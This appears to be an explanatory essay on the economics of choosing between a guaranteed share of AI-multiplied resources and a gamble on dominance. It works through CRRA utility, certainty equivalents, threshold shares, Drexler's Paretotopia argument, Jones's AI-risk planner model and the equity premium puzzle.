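# How much growth makes a guaranteed share better than a gamble on dominance

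## What choice is being compared, and how can its two sides be measured?

Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence to multiply the resources available to humanity, possibly by a factor of a thousand or more. A state, company or coalition that expects this growth has two broad options. It can agree on a division with its rivals and take a guaranteed share, or it can gamble on dominance, meaning sole control of all or nearly all of the enlarged resources, and risk ending up with little. Some writers call the means to dominance a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can stop the actor who has it.

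Comparing the two options starts with the growth multiple, G, which is total resources after the expansion divided by total resources today. If the total grows by half, G is 1.5. The share, s, is the fraction of the enlarged total that an actor receives under a settlement. If the actor gambles instead, it wins with probability p and gets W, or loses and keeps L.

The sixth, γ (gamma), describes the actor's tastes, while the other five describe the situation. It is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when holdings rise by one percent. An actor with a γ of zero cares only about the average result and values a 50% chance of 200 units the same as 100 units for certain. The higher γ is, the lower the average result an actor will accept to avoid the risk.

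### Drexler's argument

The claim that growth itself favors sharing in this choice comes mainly from the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler (2018) presented it at a London conference of the effective altruism movement in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and returned to it in an essay with the same title on 13 August 2024. "Paretotopian" comes from the economist's term "Pareto-preferred", which describes an outcome that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is the set of possible futures in which every party gains a great deal.

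Drexler starts with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so anything one gains, the other loses. He then enlarges the stock, first by 50 percent and then a thousandfold, and considers what happens if one party takes 90 percent.

Drexler makes the point with diagrams, but numbers can also illustrate it. Suppose two parties start with 1 unit each, for a total of 2. If the total grows by 50 percent to 3 units, an even split gives each party 1.5. If one party takes 90 percent, it has 2.7 and its rival has 0.3, less than a third of what the rival began with. If the total instead grows a thousandfold to 2,000 units, a party that takes 90 percent has 1,800, and its rival still has 200, two hundred times its original holdings. The size of the expansion also determines whether taking 90 percent of the total is greedier than taking all the growth and leaving the rival with its original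 unit. Taking all the growth gives a party 2 units after the small expansion, less than the 2.7 it would get by taking 90 percent, but 1,999 units after the large one, more than the 1,800 it would get by taking 90 percent.

These quantities alone don't show how much a party wants the extra 40 percent, so Drexler measures value by the logarithm of holdings, which he adopts in the talk "for illustrative purposes". On a logarithmic scale equal ratios count equally, so in the essay's example, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler concludes that after a thousandfold expansion, the difference between having 50 percent and having 90 percent is relatively small from the parties' current position.

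The word "relatively" matters there, because under logarithmic utility the step from 50 to 90 percent is worth ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, at every growth multiple. The gain from an even split rises with growth, from ln 1.5 (about 0.41) in the small expansion to ln 1,000 (about 6.9) in the large one. In this illustration, which uses Drexler's scenarios, the step from 50 to 90 percent is worth nearly one and a half times as much as the gain from sharing in the first case and under a tenth as much in the second.

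That would give a party no reason for restraint if it could take 90 percent safely. In the talk, Drexler answers that "greed brings risk". He argues that trying to take nearly everything provokes conflict that a fair-looking offer would not, and that once a party allows for the chance of failure, grabbing is worse than settling. The essay adds that the possible losses include global destruction. But Drexler doesn't estimate the chance of winning or how much a defeated party would keep, and he doesn't calculate how the answer would change with a measure of value other than the logarithm. His argument has the right elements, but whether it holds depends on those missing numbers.

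The argument also depends on timing. Drexler notes that the world economy has typically grown by around 3.5 percent a year. At that pace, a 50 percent expansion takes about 12 years and a thousandfold one about 200, far longer than any government or board plans for. The argument requires actors to face one decision that covers the whole expansion, and Drexler says explicitly that a series of small decisions would not be equivalent. He also concedes that the wish for relative status limits how far goals align, that the wish for power over others "remains problematic", and, in a footnote, that a single utility function may not fit people's preferences across such a range of wealth.

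Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contains an earlier version of this idea. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of its discussion of collaboration, rivals may find it easier to agree on an equitable outcome than they expect, because people get diminishing returns from resources. The summary adds, as Drexler's talk does not, that returns may diminish less in future, for instance if resources can buy longer lives and not just more entertainment than people have time for. A more recent version comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Its *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) compares a guaranteed division between great powers with a gamble that carries both a chance at a decisive strategic advantage and a chance of losing almost everything.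 Unlike Drexler, it puts numbers on the gamble.

### Utility and the value of an extra unit

The standard tool for such a calculation is expected utility. It assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The actor then picks the option with the highest total. This differs from averaging the resources themselves because utility need not rise in proportion to them. For most people, an extra $10,000 a year matters a great deal at an income of $20,000 but hardly at all at $2 million. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility, where marginal utility is the value of one more unit.

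Diminishing marginal utility alone produces risk aversion. If each additional unit is worth less than the one before, losing 100 units hurts more than gaining 100 units helps, so an even bet between the two is a bad bet. The same reasoning can favor a safer option with a lower average payoff. *Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) gives the example of choosing $40 for certain over a 50% chance of $100, which is worth $50 on average.

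How fast the value of an extra unit falls is a matter of degree, and the usual way to capture it with a single number is the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function. For holdings c, it is:

u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ln c, when γ = 1

The logarithm replaces the first formula at γ = 1, where that formula would divide by zero. It is the formula's limit there, up to a constant that doesn't affect choices. Drexler's measure of value is therefore one member of this family. When γ = 0, the function is a straight line and the actor is neutral toward risk.

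The slope of the function, c^(−γ), is the value of one more unit, so γ sets how quickly that value falls as an actor's holdings grow. Doubling the holdings divides it by 2^γ, which is 2 if γ is 1, 4 if γ is 2, 32 if γ is 5 and about a thousand if γ is 10. If γ is 30, someone whose income doubled would value a further dollar about a billionth as much as before.

"Constant" means that γ is the same for the poor and the rich, before and after the expansion, so only the ratios between amounts matter. If an actor prefers a guaranteed payment to a gamble, it will still prefer the payment when every amount in both is multiplied by ten. This lets one formula cover both household incomes and a superpower's resources, but constant γ is a strong assumption.

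Whether utility has an upper or lower limit matters for gambles with very large stakes. When γ is greater than 1, utility is negative and rises toward zero as holdings grow, so there is a limit to how good any win can be. But utility falls without limit as holdings approach zero. When γ is below 1, utility has a lower limit but no upper limit, and logarithmic utility has neither.

### The certainty equivalent

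Utilities are awkward to compare directly because their units are arbitrary. The certainty equivalent converts a gamble's utility back into resources. It is the guaranteed amount that an actor values exactly as much as the gamble, so the actor should accept any larger guaranteed amount instead of gambling.

To compute it, take the utility of each outcome, average those utilities using the probabilities, and then find the amount whose utility equals that average. For a gamble that pays W with probability p and L otherwise, the result is:

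CE = (p·W^(1−γ) + (1−p)·L^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)), when γ is not 1

CE = W^p · L^(1−p), when γ = 1

A toy example in the appendix to the Forethought paper shows why this matters for sharing. Two agents face two equally likely states of the world. In the first, one agent has 100 units and the other has 25, and in the second the amounts are reversed. Each agent's utility is the square root of its holdings, which corresponds to a γ of one half. The square roots are 10 and 5, so each agent's expected utility is 7.5. Squaring that gives a certainty equivalent of 56.25 units. But the total is 125 in either state, so if the two agree beforehand to split it evenly, each has 62.5 for certain. Both are better off because the agreement removes their risk, even though it doesn't increase the total. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that anyone with diminishing marginal utility prefers getting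 a gamble's average payoff for certain to taking the gamble.

Different values of γ are easier to understand with sums that people can imagine. In *The consumption of stockholders and nonstockholders*, Mankiw and Zeldes (1991) ask what guaranteed amount of consumption a person would find just as good as an even chance of consuming $50,000 or $100,000.

With logarithmic utility, the answer is the square root of 50,000 × 100,000, or about $70,700. With γ = 2, the utility function reduces to −1/c. The two utilities are then −0.00002 and −0.00001, their average is −0.000015, and the amount with that utility is about $66,700. The table gives the answer for a range of coefficients. The rows for 0 and 2 and the entire last column are illustrations computed from the same formula. The other amounts are rounded from Mankiw and Zeldes.

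| γ | Guaranteed amount as good as the gamble | Sacrifice from the $75,000 average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $75,000 | none |
| 1 | $70,700 | $4,300 |
| 2 | $66,700 | $8,300 |
| 3 | $63,200 | $11,800 |
| 5 | $58,600 | $16,400 |
| 10 | $54,000 | $21,000 |
| 20 | $51,900 | $23,100 |
| 30 | $51,200 | $23,800 |

A reader who would accept $65,000 for certain, but nothing lower, has a γ of about 2.5, at least for this gamble. At high values of γ, the amounts bunch together just above $50,000 because no one would accept less than the gamble's worst outcome. Someone with a γ of 30 would take a certain $51,300 over a coin flip that pays either $50,000 or $100,000. Mankiw and Zeldes devised the test because stock returns, interpreted using the standard theory, seemed to imply coefficients of that size. They found such choices hard to believe, even at a γ of 20, where the certain amount is $51,900. Estimates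 from other kinds of evidence are often far lower.

### Two equal rivals

The choice between a share and a gamble on dominance has the same structure as the test with $50,000 and $100,000, but the outcomes differ far more. In a standard case, two equal rivals hold 1 unit each today, and the total then grows by the multiple G, from 2 units to 2G. An even split, with s at one half, gives each of them G. If they fight for dominance instead, the winner has 2G and the loser keeps its original 1 unit. The win-to-lose ratio, m, is the winner's holdings divided by the loser's, which here is 2G. For a thousandfold expansion, m is 2,000, compared with 2 in the dollar gamble.

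The totals don't quite add up. If the winner has all 2G units, nothing is left for the loser's 1 unit, so strictly the winner should have 2G − 1. At G = 1,000 the discrepancy is one part in two thousand and makes no practical difference. At G = 1.5 it is a third of the total, enough to reverse the answer for an actor with logarithmic utility. The case therefore suits large expansions, and its results for small ones may be unreliable.

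Suppose G = 1,000 and each rival has an even chance of winning. A settlement offers 1,000 units for certain. The gamble offers 2,000 or 1, which is almost exactly 1,000 on average, so a risk-neutral actor has no reason to prefer either. For an actor with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the gamble's certainty equivalent is the square root of 2,000 × 1, or about 45 units, and the settlement is worth more than twenty times that. With γ = 2, the certainty equivalent is about 2 units. Raising γ from 1 to 2 therefore lowers the certainty equivalent by more than 95 percent, compared with only about 6 percent, or $4,000, in the dollar gamble.

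## Why does the effect of growth depend on what the loser keeps?

In the contest between equal rivals with thousandfold growth, the loser kept its original 1 unit. Suppose instead that the winner takes 90 percent of the 2,000 units and the loser keeps the other 200. At even odds, an actor with logarithmic utility now values the gamble at 600 guaranteed units, up from about 45. For an actor with a γ of 2, the figure rises from about 2 units to 360. The growth, the odds and the actor's preferences are the same, and the winner gets a little less, so the gamble is worth more only because the loser keeps more.

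### The threshold share

The threshold share, s*, is the certainty equivalent as a fraction of what the winner gets. If the winner takes all or nearly all of the enlarged total, s* is also the smallest fraction of the total that an actor should accept instead of gambling.

The derivation starts from the certainty equivalent when γ is not 1:

CE = (p·W^(1−γ) + (1−p)·L^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

Since m is W/L, putting W/m in place of L turns L^(1−γ) into W^(1−γ)·m^(γ−1). Both terms now contain W^(1−γ), which comes out as a common factor:

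CE = (W^(1−γ)·[p + (1−p)·m^(γ−1)])^(1/(1−γ))

The outer exponent turns W^(1−γ) back into W. Dividing both sides by W leaves the threshold share. For γ = 1, the same substitution in W^p·L^(1−p) gives W·m^(−(1−p)), so the two formulas are:

s* = [p + (1−p)·m^(γ−1)]^(−1/(γ−1)), when γ is not 1

s* = m^(−(1−p)), when γ = 1

Suppose an actor has a 90 percent chance of winning 2,000 units and a 10 percent chance of ending up with 1. If γ is 2, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.1 × 2,000, or 200.9, so s* is 1/200.9, about half a percent. With logarithmic utility, s* is 2,000^(−0.1), or 47 percent. A risk-neutral actor would need a guaranteed 90 percent.

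### When growth multiplies every outcome

The growth multiple doesn't appear in these formulas because, under CRRA, only the ratios between amounts matter. Growth that multiplies W and L by the same factor therefore leaves the threshold share unchanged. Multiplying every amount by a common factor multiplies every utility by a common factor or, if utility is logarithmic, adds the same constant to each, so the options stay in the same order (Wakker, 2008, *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*). Growth strengthens the case for a share only if it raises the winner's holdings by a larger factor than the loser's.

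According to Wakker, no other utility functions have this property, so the conclusion depends on the assumption of constant relative risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill instead use constant absolute risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth w is 1 − e^(−αw) and the size of the stakes matters. With α at one millionth, their hypothetical AI is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. If every amount were 10,000 times larger, the same formula implies that it would much prefer the certain $10 million. For such an actor, growth would favor the guaranteed share even if the loser's holdings grew in proportion to the winner's.

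### Drexler's claim

Under CRRA, then, Drexler's argument depends on what happens to a party that tries for 90 percent and fails. The useful quantity here is the break-even probability, p*, the win probability at which the share and the gamble are equally good. If S is the amount that the settlement provides:

p* = [u(S) − u(L)] / [u(W) − u(L)]

The numerator is what a loser gives up by not settling. The denominator is that amount plus what a winner gains by not settling.

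With logarithmic utility, taking 90 percent instead of 50 always adds 0.59. If a failed attempt returns the party to its original 1 unit, it loses the whole gain from an even split, which is 0.41 after a 50 percent expansion and 6.9 after a thousandfold one. The break-even probability of winning is then 0.41/(0.41 + 0.59), or 41 percent, in the small expansion and 92 percent in the large one. In this illustration, growth makes the guaranteed share more attractive relative to the gamble, as Drexler claims.

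If failure instead means that the rival takes the 90 percent, the loser has 0.3 units after the small expansion and 200 after the large one. An even split would have given it five times as much in both cases. At every growth multiple, the loser forgoes ln 5, or 1.61, and the break-even probability is 73 percent. Drexler measures the stakes "as seen from the initial position". This is the right baseline if a loser ends up at the initial position, but it can mislead otherwise.

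Growth can even make the guaranteed share less attractive relative to the gamble. Suppose a victor would leave its rival 1 percent of a small total but would be more generous with a huge one and leave 10 percent. As the total grows, m, the ratio of the victor's share to the rival's, falls from 99 to 9. The chance of winning that an actor with logarithmic utility needs before it turns down an even split then falls from 85 percent to 73 percent.

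In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler concedes that most people would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than a windfall of $100 million, and takes this as a sign that preferences depend on people's position when they choose. A higher γ would produce the same pattern without that assumption. With γ = 2, doubling $100,000 is worth a thousand times as much as doubling $100 million, and the value of moving from a 50 to a 90 percent share shrinks as the total grows, from about 0.30 after the small expansion to 0.0004 after the large one. This shrinkage alone doesn't favor sharing, because if the loser always keeps 10 percent, the loss from ending up with 10 percent instead of 50 shrinks just as fast, and the break-even probability is 90 percent at every growth multiple.

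### Three ranges of risk aversion

If the loser's holdings stay fixed while the winner's grow, m rises with G. How far this pushes an actor toward sharing depends on whether γ is below, at or above 1. The table shows this for an actor with a 90 percent chance of winning.

| γ | s* when m is 2,000 | s* when m is 2 million | As m grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | s* stays at 90% |
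| 0.5 | 81.4% | 81.0% | s* approaches 81% |
| 1 | 47% | 23% | s* approaches zero, while the certainty equivalent keeps rising |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.0005% | the certainty equivalent approaches 10L |
| 3 | 0.16% | 0.00016% | the certainty equivalent approaches 3.2L |

When γ is below 1, m^(γ−1) shrinks toward zero as m grows, so the threshold share falls only as far as p^(1/(1−γ)). Utility in this range is bounded below, which limits how bad losing can be, but it is unbounded above. Once the prize is big enough, the actor is comparing the share with a gamble between the whole prize and practically nothing, and more growth hardly changes that comparison. For an actor with a γ of 0.5 and a 90 percent chance of winning, the lower limit on the threshold share is 81 percent, so it would reject a half share however large the growth.

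At γ = 1 the threshold share falls to zero as m grows, but often slowly. For an actor with even odds, the threshold halves each time m quadruples. With a 90 percent chance of winning, m has to rise about a thousandfold (2^10) to halve it, which is why another thousandfold expansion in the table only takes the threshold from 47 to 23 percent.

In an example from Forethought, the United States and China each control 10 units today. The winner of a contest between them would have 10,000 units and the loser would fall to 1. With logarithmic utility, the certainty equivalent is 10^(4p), where p is the chance of winning. At even odds that is 100 units, far below the 5,000 each would get from an even split, and at 90 percent odds it is about 4,000. If the loser kept all 10 of its units instead, the certainty equivalent at even odds would be about 316, more than three times as high.

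Above 1, the certainty equivalent itself stops growing. The term W^(1−γ) vanishes as W increases, and what remains is:

CE ≤ L·(1−p)^(−1/(γ−1))

With γ = 2 and even odds, this ceiling is 2L, twice what the loser keeps. If the chance of winning is 90 percent, the ceiling is 10L, and at 99 percent it is 100L. The ceiling does not depend on the size of the prize, so an actor with γ = 2 and a 90 percent chance of winning would always prefer a guaranteed 11L to the gamble.

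In an example from Wakker, someone with a γ of 2 prefers $2 for certain to an even chance of $1 or any larger sum, and prefers two cents to an even chance of one cent or a million dollars. Wakker uses this to warn about how CRRA functions behave near zero, which he considers undesirable in many applications. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that the problem doesn't arise if the smallest amount involved is at least a tenth of the largest. In the thousandfold contest, the smallest amount is a two-thousandth of the largest. So the strongest results in favor of sharing, those for a γ of 2 or more, come from a part of the curve where Wakker advises caution.

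The change at a γ of 1 is also more gradual than the limits suggest. At 90 percent odds and an m of 2,000, the threshold share is 58 percent for a γ of 0.9, 47 percent for a γ of 1 and 34 percent for a γ of 1.1. An actor with a γ of 1.1 does have a ceiling, but it's ten billion times the loser's holdings, far more than a thousandfold expansion would reach.

The effect of growth also depends on whether a settlement promises a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of the prize. Thornley and MacAskill point out that if utility has no upper limit, some prize is always large enough to make an actor gamble, however much the other side offers and however poor the odds. They mean an offer that doesn't grow with the prize. With logarithmic utility, gambling on a large enough prize is better than any fixed payment, provided that the loser keeps something. But a fixed share grows with the prize, so even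 a small share eventually becomes better than the gamble. A promise of half the future is therefore much more robust to growth than a promise of a thousand units, even if the two are worth the same today.

### A loser with nothing

The next table holds growth at a thousandfold and varies what the loser keeps. A settlement gives each rival 1,000 units, while the winner of a contest gets whatever the loser doesn't keep. The entries are break-even probabilities, and all of them are illustrative.

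| Loser keeps | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 units | 62% | 73% | 90% |
| 30 units | 67% | 84% | 98.5% |
| 1 unit | 70% | 91% | 99.95% |
| 0.01 units | 71% | 94% | 99.9995% |
| nothing | 71% | never gambles | never gambles |

An actor with a γ of 0.5 barely cares whether defeat leaves it with 1 unit or none. For an actor with a γ of 2, the decision to gamble depends almost entirely on what the loser keeps. It would accept a 1 in 10 risk of ending up with 200 units, but only a 1 in 2,000 risk of ending up with 1 unit, or a 1 in 200,000 risk of ending up with a hundredth of a unit.

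The method fails in the last row. When γ is 1 or more, utility has no lower limit, so any chance of ending up with nothing, however slight, makes the gamble's expected utility minus infinity. The actor would therefore prefer any guaranteed share above zero, however small, to a 99.9999 percent chance of everything. The method also can't distinguish a one in a billion risk of ruin from a one in two risk, because both gambles have an expected utility of minus infinity.

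Some people do answer survey questions this way. Wakker describes the standard gamble, which health researchers use to measure how much people value years of life. Subjects compare a guaranteed number of healthy years with a gamble between their full life expectancy and immediate death. Researchers have often found that subjects won't accept any risk of death. Giving death a utility of minus infinity fits those answers, but then, as Wakker notes, researchers can't use them to measure how much people value the years in between.

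Wakker suggests practical repairs, such as cutting utility off at some low level or adding a small constant to every amount. These make the calculation finite, but the answer can depend heavily on the repair. For example, a gamble might offer even odds of winning 2,000 units or being left with nothing. With logarithmic utility, adding 0.01 to every amount gives a certainty equivalent of about 4.5 units, while adding a millionth gives about 0.045. The second answer is a hundredth of the first, and nobody can observe which constant is right.

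The same difficulty arises when the loser keeps something, because somebody has to decide what counts as zero. Economists sometimes set zero at the level of starvation or ruin and count only what people have above it. Wakker's example is a study of Indian farmers in which zero was the minimum consumption each household needed to survive. If a defeated rival keeps 1 unit but needs 0.9 of it to survive, only 0.1 counts. At even odds and with logarithmic utility, this lowers the certainty equivalent of the thousandfold contest from about 45 units to about 15.

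### Losing as death

For a person, the worst result of a contest may be death, which isn't the same as living with nothing. People often accept small risks of death, for instance by taking dangerous jobs that pay more, so death can't be infinitely bad for them. We can use these choices to put a finite value on it.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In his model, a planner weighs growth against extinction on behalf of everyone. The planner has no rival, and the safe option is to keep consumption at today's level.

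Jones sets the utility of death at zero. Life must then have positive utility, or nobody would prefer it to death. The ordinary CRRA formula doesn't guarantee that, because it gives only negative utilities when γ is above 1. Jones therefore adds a constant, ū, to the utility of being alive:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + ln c, when γ = 1

A constant like this doesn't affect choices when the actor is sure to survive, because it adds the same amount to every outcome. It does matter if the actor might die, because the constant is added only to outcomes in which the actor survives.

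Jones calculates ū from the value of a year of life. Studies typically value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. In the model, this ratio is u(c)/(c·u′(c)), where u′(c) is marginal utility. If today's consumption is set to 1, ū must be 6 for logarithmic utility and 7 for γ = 2.

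The planner then chooses how long to run the AI. Each year raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Continuing is worthwhile until the value of a year of life, as a multiple of consumption, reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the risk, which is 10. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, so ln c has to reach 4. This takes 40 years, raises consumption 55-fold and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen only 1.57-fold, after four and a half years and with a 4 percent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, the planner stops when consumption has risen 1.27-fold, with a 2 percent chance of extinction.

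Jones calls his annual risk figures "completely made up", and the results are sensitive to them. If the risk is 2 percent a year, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts the AI at any of the three values of γ. The contrast between values of γ is more robust. Jones also considers an AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption. If γ is 1 or less, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction, a result that Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 2, the planner accepts a risk of about 7 percent, and if γ is 3, 2.6 percent. With a γ of 2, infinite consumption would be worth 7 a year, compared with 6 for life today, so the planner has little to gain.

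His constant can also be applied to the contest between equal rivals, though his paper doesn't do this. With G at 1,000 and logarithmic utility, an even split is worth 6 + ln 1,000, or 12.9, and winning is worth 6 + ln 2,000, or 13.6. If the loser survives with its original 1 unit, p* is 0.909, so the largest acceptable risk of losing is about 9 percent. If the loser dies, losing is worth zero, p* rises to 12.9/13.6, or 0.949, and the largest acceptable risk falls to about 5 percent.

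Under logarithmic utility, replacing a defeat with a death makes only a small difference. With Jones's constant, dying is exactly as bad as living on a quarter of a percent of today's consumption, and the table above shows that the answer changes little when the loser keeps about that much. The change is larger if γ is 2. The acceptable risk then falls from 1 in 2,000 if the loser keeps 1 unit to 1 in 14,000 if it dies. Both figures assume that the actor is a person or decides like one. Jones's constant comes from the compensation individuals accept for risks to their own lives, so it may not fit a government that fears the end of the state or a company that fears bankruptcy.

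The same utility function can also justify much larger risks. Suppose an actor who declines a gamble on a thousandfold gain keeps only today's consumption, instead of half of an enlarged total. With logarithmic utility, today's consumption is worth 6 and the thousandfold gain 12.9, so the actor should accept up to a 53 percent chance of death. The rivals are cautious because an even split already gives them about 95 percent of the utility of winning, so they have little reason to risk their lives for the rest.

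Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives an extreme example in which the safe option is poor. He compares a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with about 1,400 years if it arrives and medicine keeps everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If only expected years of life for people now alive count, launching superintelligence is worthwhile at any risk of immediate death below 97 percent. In the terms used here, p* is 40/1,400, or about 3 percent.

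Longer life has this effect because extra years don't run into diminishing returns as extra consumption does. In Jones's model too, if AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the extinction risk that the planner accepts for 10 percent growth rises from 4.9 to 29 percent when γ is 2. In a contest between rivals, the effect depends on who gets the longer life. If both a settlement and a victory double the length of life, the utility of each doubles, and with logarithmic utility and death for the loser, p* stays at 0.949. If only the winner lives twice as long, p* drops to 0.47, and an actor with even odds should reject a guaranteed half share and fight.

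## How risk-averse do stock and bond returns imply people are?

The choice between a guaranteed share and a gamble depends heavily on γ, which economists have to infer from behavior. Financial markets provide a long record of that behavior. Investors choose between stocks, which pay well on average but sometimes crash, and short-term government debt, which pays little but is nearly riskless. The gap between the two average returns is the equity premium. If investors demand this premium for bearing risk, its size should show how much they dislike risk.

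### From saving to a formula

The standard theory starts with someone deciding whether to consume one more unit today or invest it. Mehra (2003), in *The Equity Premium*, derives the premium from this choice.

Under CRRA, a unit of consumption today is worth c^(−γ), which is the cost of giving it up. The investment returns R units next year, when consumption is c′, and each of those units is then worth (c′)^(−γ). People may also value next year's utility a little less than this year's, so the theory multiplies it by a patience factor, β, of perhaps 0.99. Someone who is already saving the right amount can't gain by saving slightly more or less, so the cost must equal the expected benefit:

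c^(−γ) = β · E[R · (c′)^(−γ)]

E stands for the average over possible outcomes. Dividing by c^(−γ), and writing x for the growth factor c′/c, gives a condition that holds for every asset the person can buy:

1 = β · E[R · x^(−γ)]

An asset that pays off in bad years, when x is low and an extra unit is worth more, is worth holding even if its average return is poor. This is why people buy insurance. An asset that pays off mainly in good years has to return more on average for people to hold it.

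To get a usable formula, suppose that the logarithms of R and x are normally distributed. The average of e^z for a normal variable z is e raised to the mean of z plus half its variance. For the riskless asset, whose return R_f the investor knows in advance, the condition becomes:

ln R_f = −ln β + γμ − ½γ²σ²

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of ln x. The same step for stocks, with return R_e, produces one more term, because their return varies together with consumption:

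ln E[R_e] = −ln β + γμ − ½γ²σ² + γ · Cov(ln R_e, ln x)

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves the premium, which is γ times the covariance of stock returns with consumption growth. The last simplification treats the stock market as a claim on everything the economy consumes, with growth that is equally unpredictable every year. Stock returns then move one for one with consumption growth, the covariance becomes a variance, and:

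premium = γσ²

### The equity premium puzzle

In *The Equity Premium*, Mehra and Prescott (1985) compared the theory with US data for 1889 to 1978. After inflation, stocks returned an average of 6.98 percent a year, and nearly riskless short-term debt returned 0.80 percent. The premium was 6.18 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.76. Consumption per person grew by about 1.8 percent a year, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percent.

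Mehra and Prescott's model economy has a single household, representing everyone, with CRRA preferences. Each year its consumption either grows by 5.4 percent or shrinks by 1.8 percent, with a 43 percent chance of repeating the previous year's result. These figures match the average, the variability and the slight tendency to reverse seen in actual consumption growth. They tried combinations of γ up to 10 and β between 0 and 1, and considered those that gave a riskless rate between 0 and 4 percent. The largest premium they could get was 0.35 percentage points, and the actual premium was nearly eighteen times as large.

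The cap of 10 matters because, as they point out, a large enough γ can produce almost any pair of returns. They justified the cap with studies of investors' portfolios, farmers, saving and business cycles, most of which put γ at about 2 or less. Other changes to the model made little difference. Rarer but larger swings in growth raised the maximum premium to 0.39 percentage points. Committing 90 percent of expected output to wages and other fixed claims, so that stockholders bore all the risk, added less than 0.1 points.

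The simple formula shows why the model fails. A standard deviation of 3.6 percent means a variance of only 0.00125, and the premium in logarithms is 0.0595. Dividing the premium by the variance gives a γ of 47.6. Newer data haven't removed the problem. *Short-horizon Duesenberry Equilibrium* (2026) finds that a plain CRRA model needs a γ of 37 to 48 or more for postwar US data.

Few people behave as if their γ were that high. By the CRRA formula, someone who consumes $60,000 a year and has a γ of 47.6 would pay about $5,200 to avoid a coin flip that adds or subtracts $6,000. With a γ of 2, the same person would pay $600. In the earlier test with $50,000 and $100,000, someone with a γ of 47.6 would accept a certain $50,750 instead of the gamble. In a contest over dominance, an actor with the same γ and a 99.99 percent chance of winning 2,000 units, who would keep 1 unit after losing, would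 settle for a guaranteed 1.22 units.

### Why riskless debt pays so little

A high γ also causes a problem with the riskless rate, whose formula has three terms. Impatience, −ln β, raises the rate because people want to consume now. Growth raises it through γμ because people who expect to be richer next year want to borrow. They can't all borrow at once, so the rate has to rise until they no longer want to. Uncertainty lowers the rate through ½γ²σ² because people save as a precaution.

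At moderate values of γ, the growth term is much larger than the precautionary one. With a γ of 10 and a β of 0.99, Mehra gets a riskless rate of 12.7 percent, while the historical average was under 1 percent. The economist Philippe Weil named this mismatch the risk-free rate puzzle. The same values give a premium of 1.4 points, which is still far too small.

The precautionary term grows with the square of γ, so it eventually exceeds the growth term. At a γ of 47.6, growth adds about 82 percentage points to the logarithmic rate and precaution subtracts about 142. Impatience would have to add about 60 points to bring the rate back to 0.8 percent, which takes a β of 0.55, meaning that people value next year's utility at barely half of this year's.

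Even then, the match is sensitive to small changes in γ and growth. With β held at 0.55, lowering γ from 47.6 to 45 raises the riskless rate from 0.8 percent to about 12 percent. With γ kept at 47.6, average growth one percentage point higher would raise the rate to about 62 percent. Mehra notes that South Korea grew much faster than the United States throughout the 1980s, yet its real interest rates were not appreciably higher.

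### Risks that average consumption hides

One response is to keep CRRA and argue that investors face more risk than ninety years of average US consumption suggest. In 1988 the economist Thomas Rietz proposed that investors fear a rare collapse. With a 1 in 100 chance each year of a 25 percent fall in consumption, a γ of 10 is enough to explain the premium.

Mehra objects that the United States had no such fall in a century of data. He also argues that riskless rates should have moved with the fear of catastrophe, for instance before and after the Cuban Missile Crisis, but did not. Robert Barro later answered with data from many countries, in which wars and depressions caused disasters at a rate of about 1.7 percent a year. Barro added that governments may default in a catastrophe, which raises interest rates and works against the downward effect of precaution. His model accounts for the premium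 with a γ of about 4.

The average disaster in those data was a fall of about 29 percent. At a γ of 4, such a fall makes an extra unit of consumption four times as valuable, so an asset that crashes then must offer high returns in ordinary years. If every disaster were of average size, γ would have to be about 7 to produce the historical premium. Barro can use a lower value because some disasters were far worse than average, and those contribute most to the calculated premium.

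Gerrit Meyerheim of LMU Munich keeps an ordinary γ but gives extra weight to bad outcomes. According to the 190researchblog post *The Market Prices Disasters as 1‑in‑8 (Even If History Says 1‑in‑60)*, the model in his working paper matches long-run returns if investors price assets as if a disaster had a 13 percent chance each year, about eight times its actual frequency. If actors also weigh catastrophes this way outside financial markets, γ alone understates their reluctance to risk a crushing defeat.

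Averages also hide the risks of individual households. When one family loses an income and another gains one, average consumption doesn't change, but the first family may be in serious trouble. Layoffs are more common in recessions, when stocks also do badly, so stocks protect poorly against losing a job. Mehra and Prescott (2003), in *The Equity Premium in Retrospect*, report that Brav, Constantinides and Geczy could reconcile the premium with US household consumption at a γ between 2 and 4, but could not reconcile it with average consumption at any γ.

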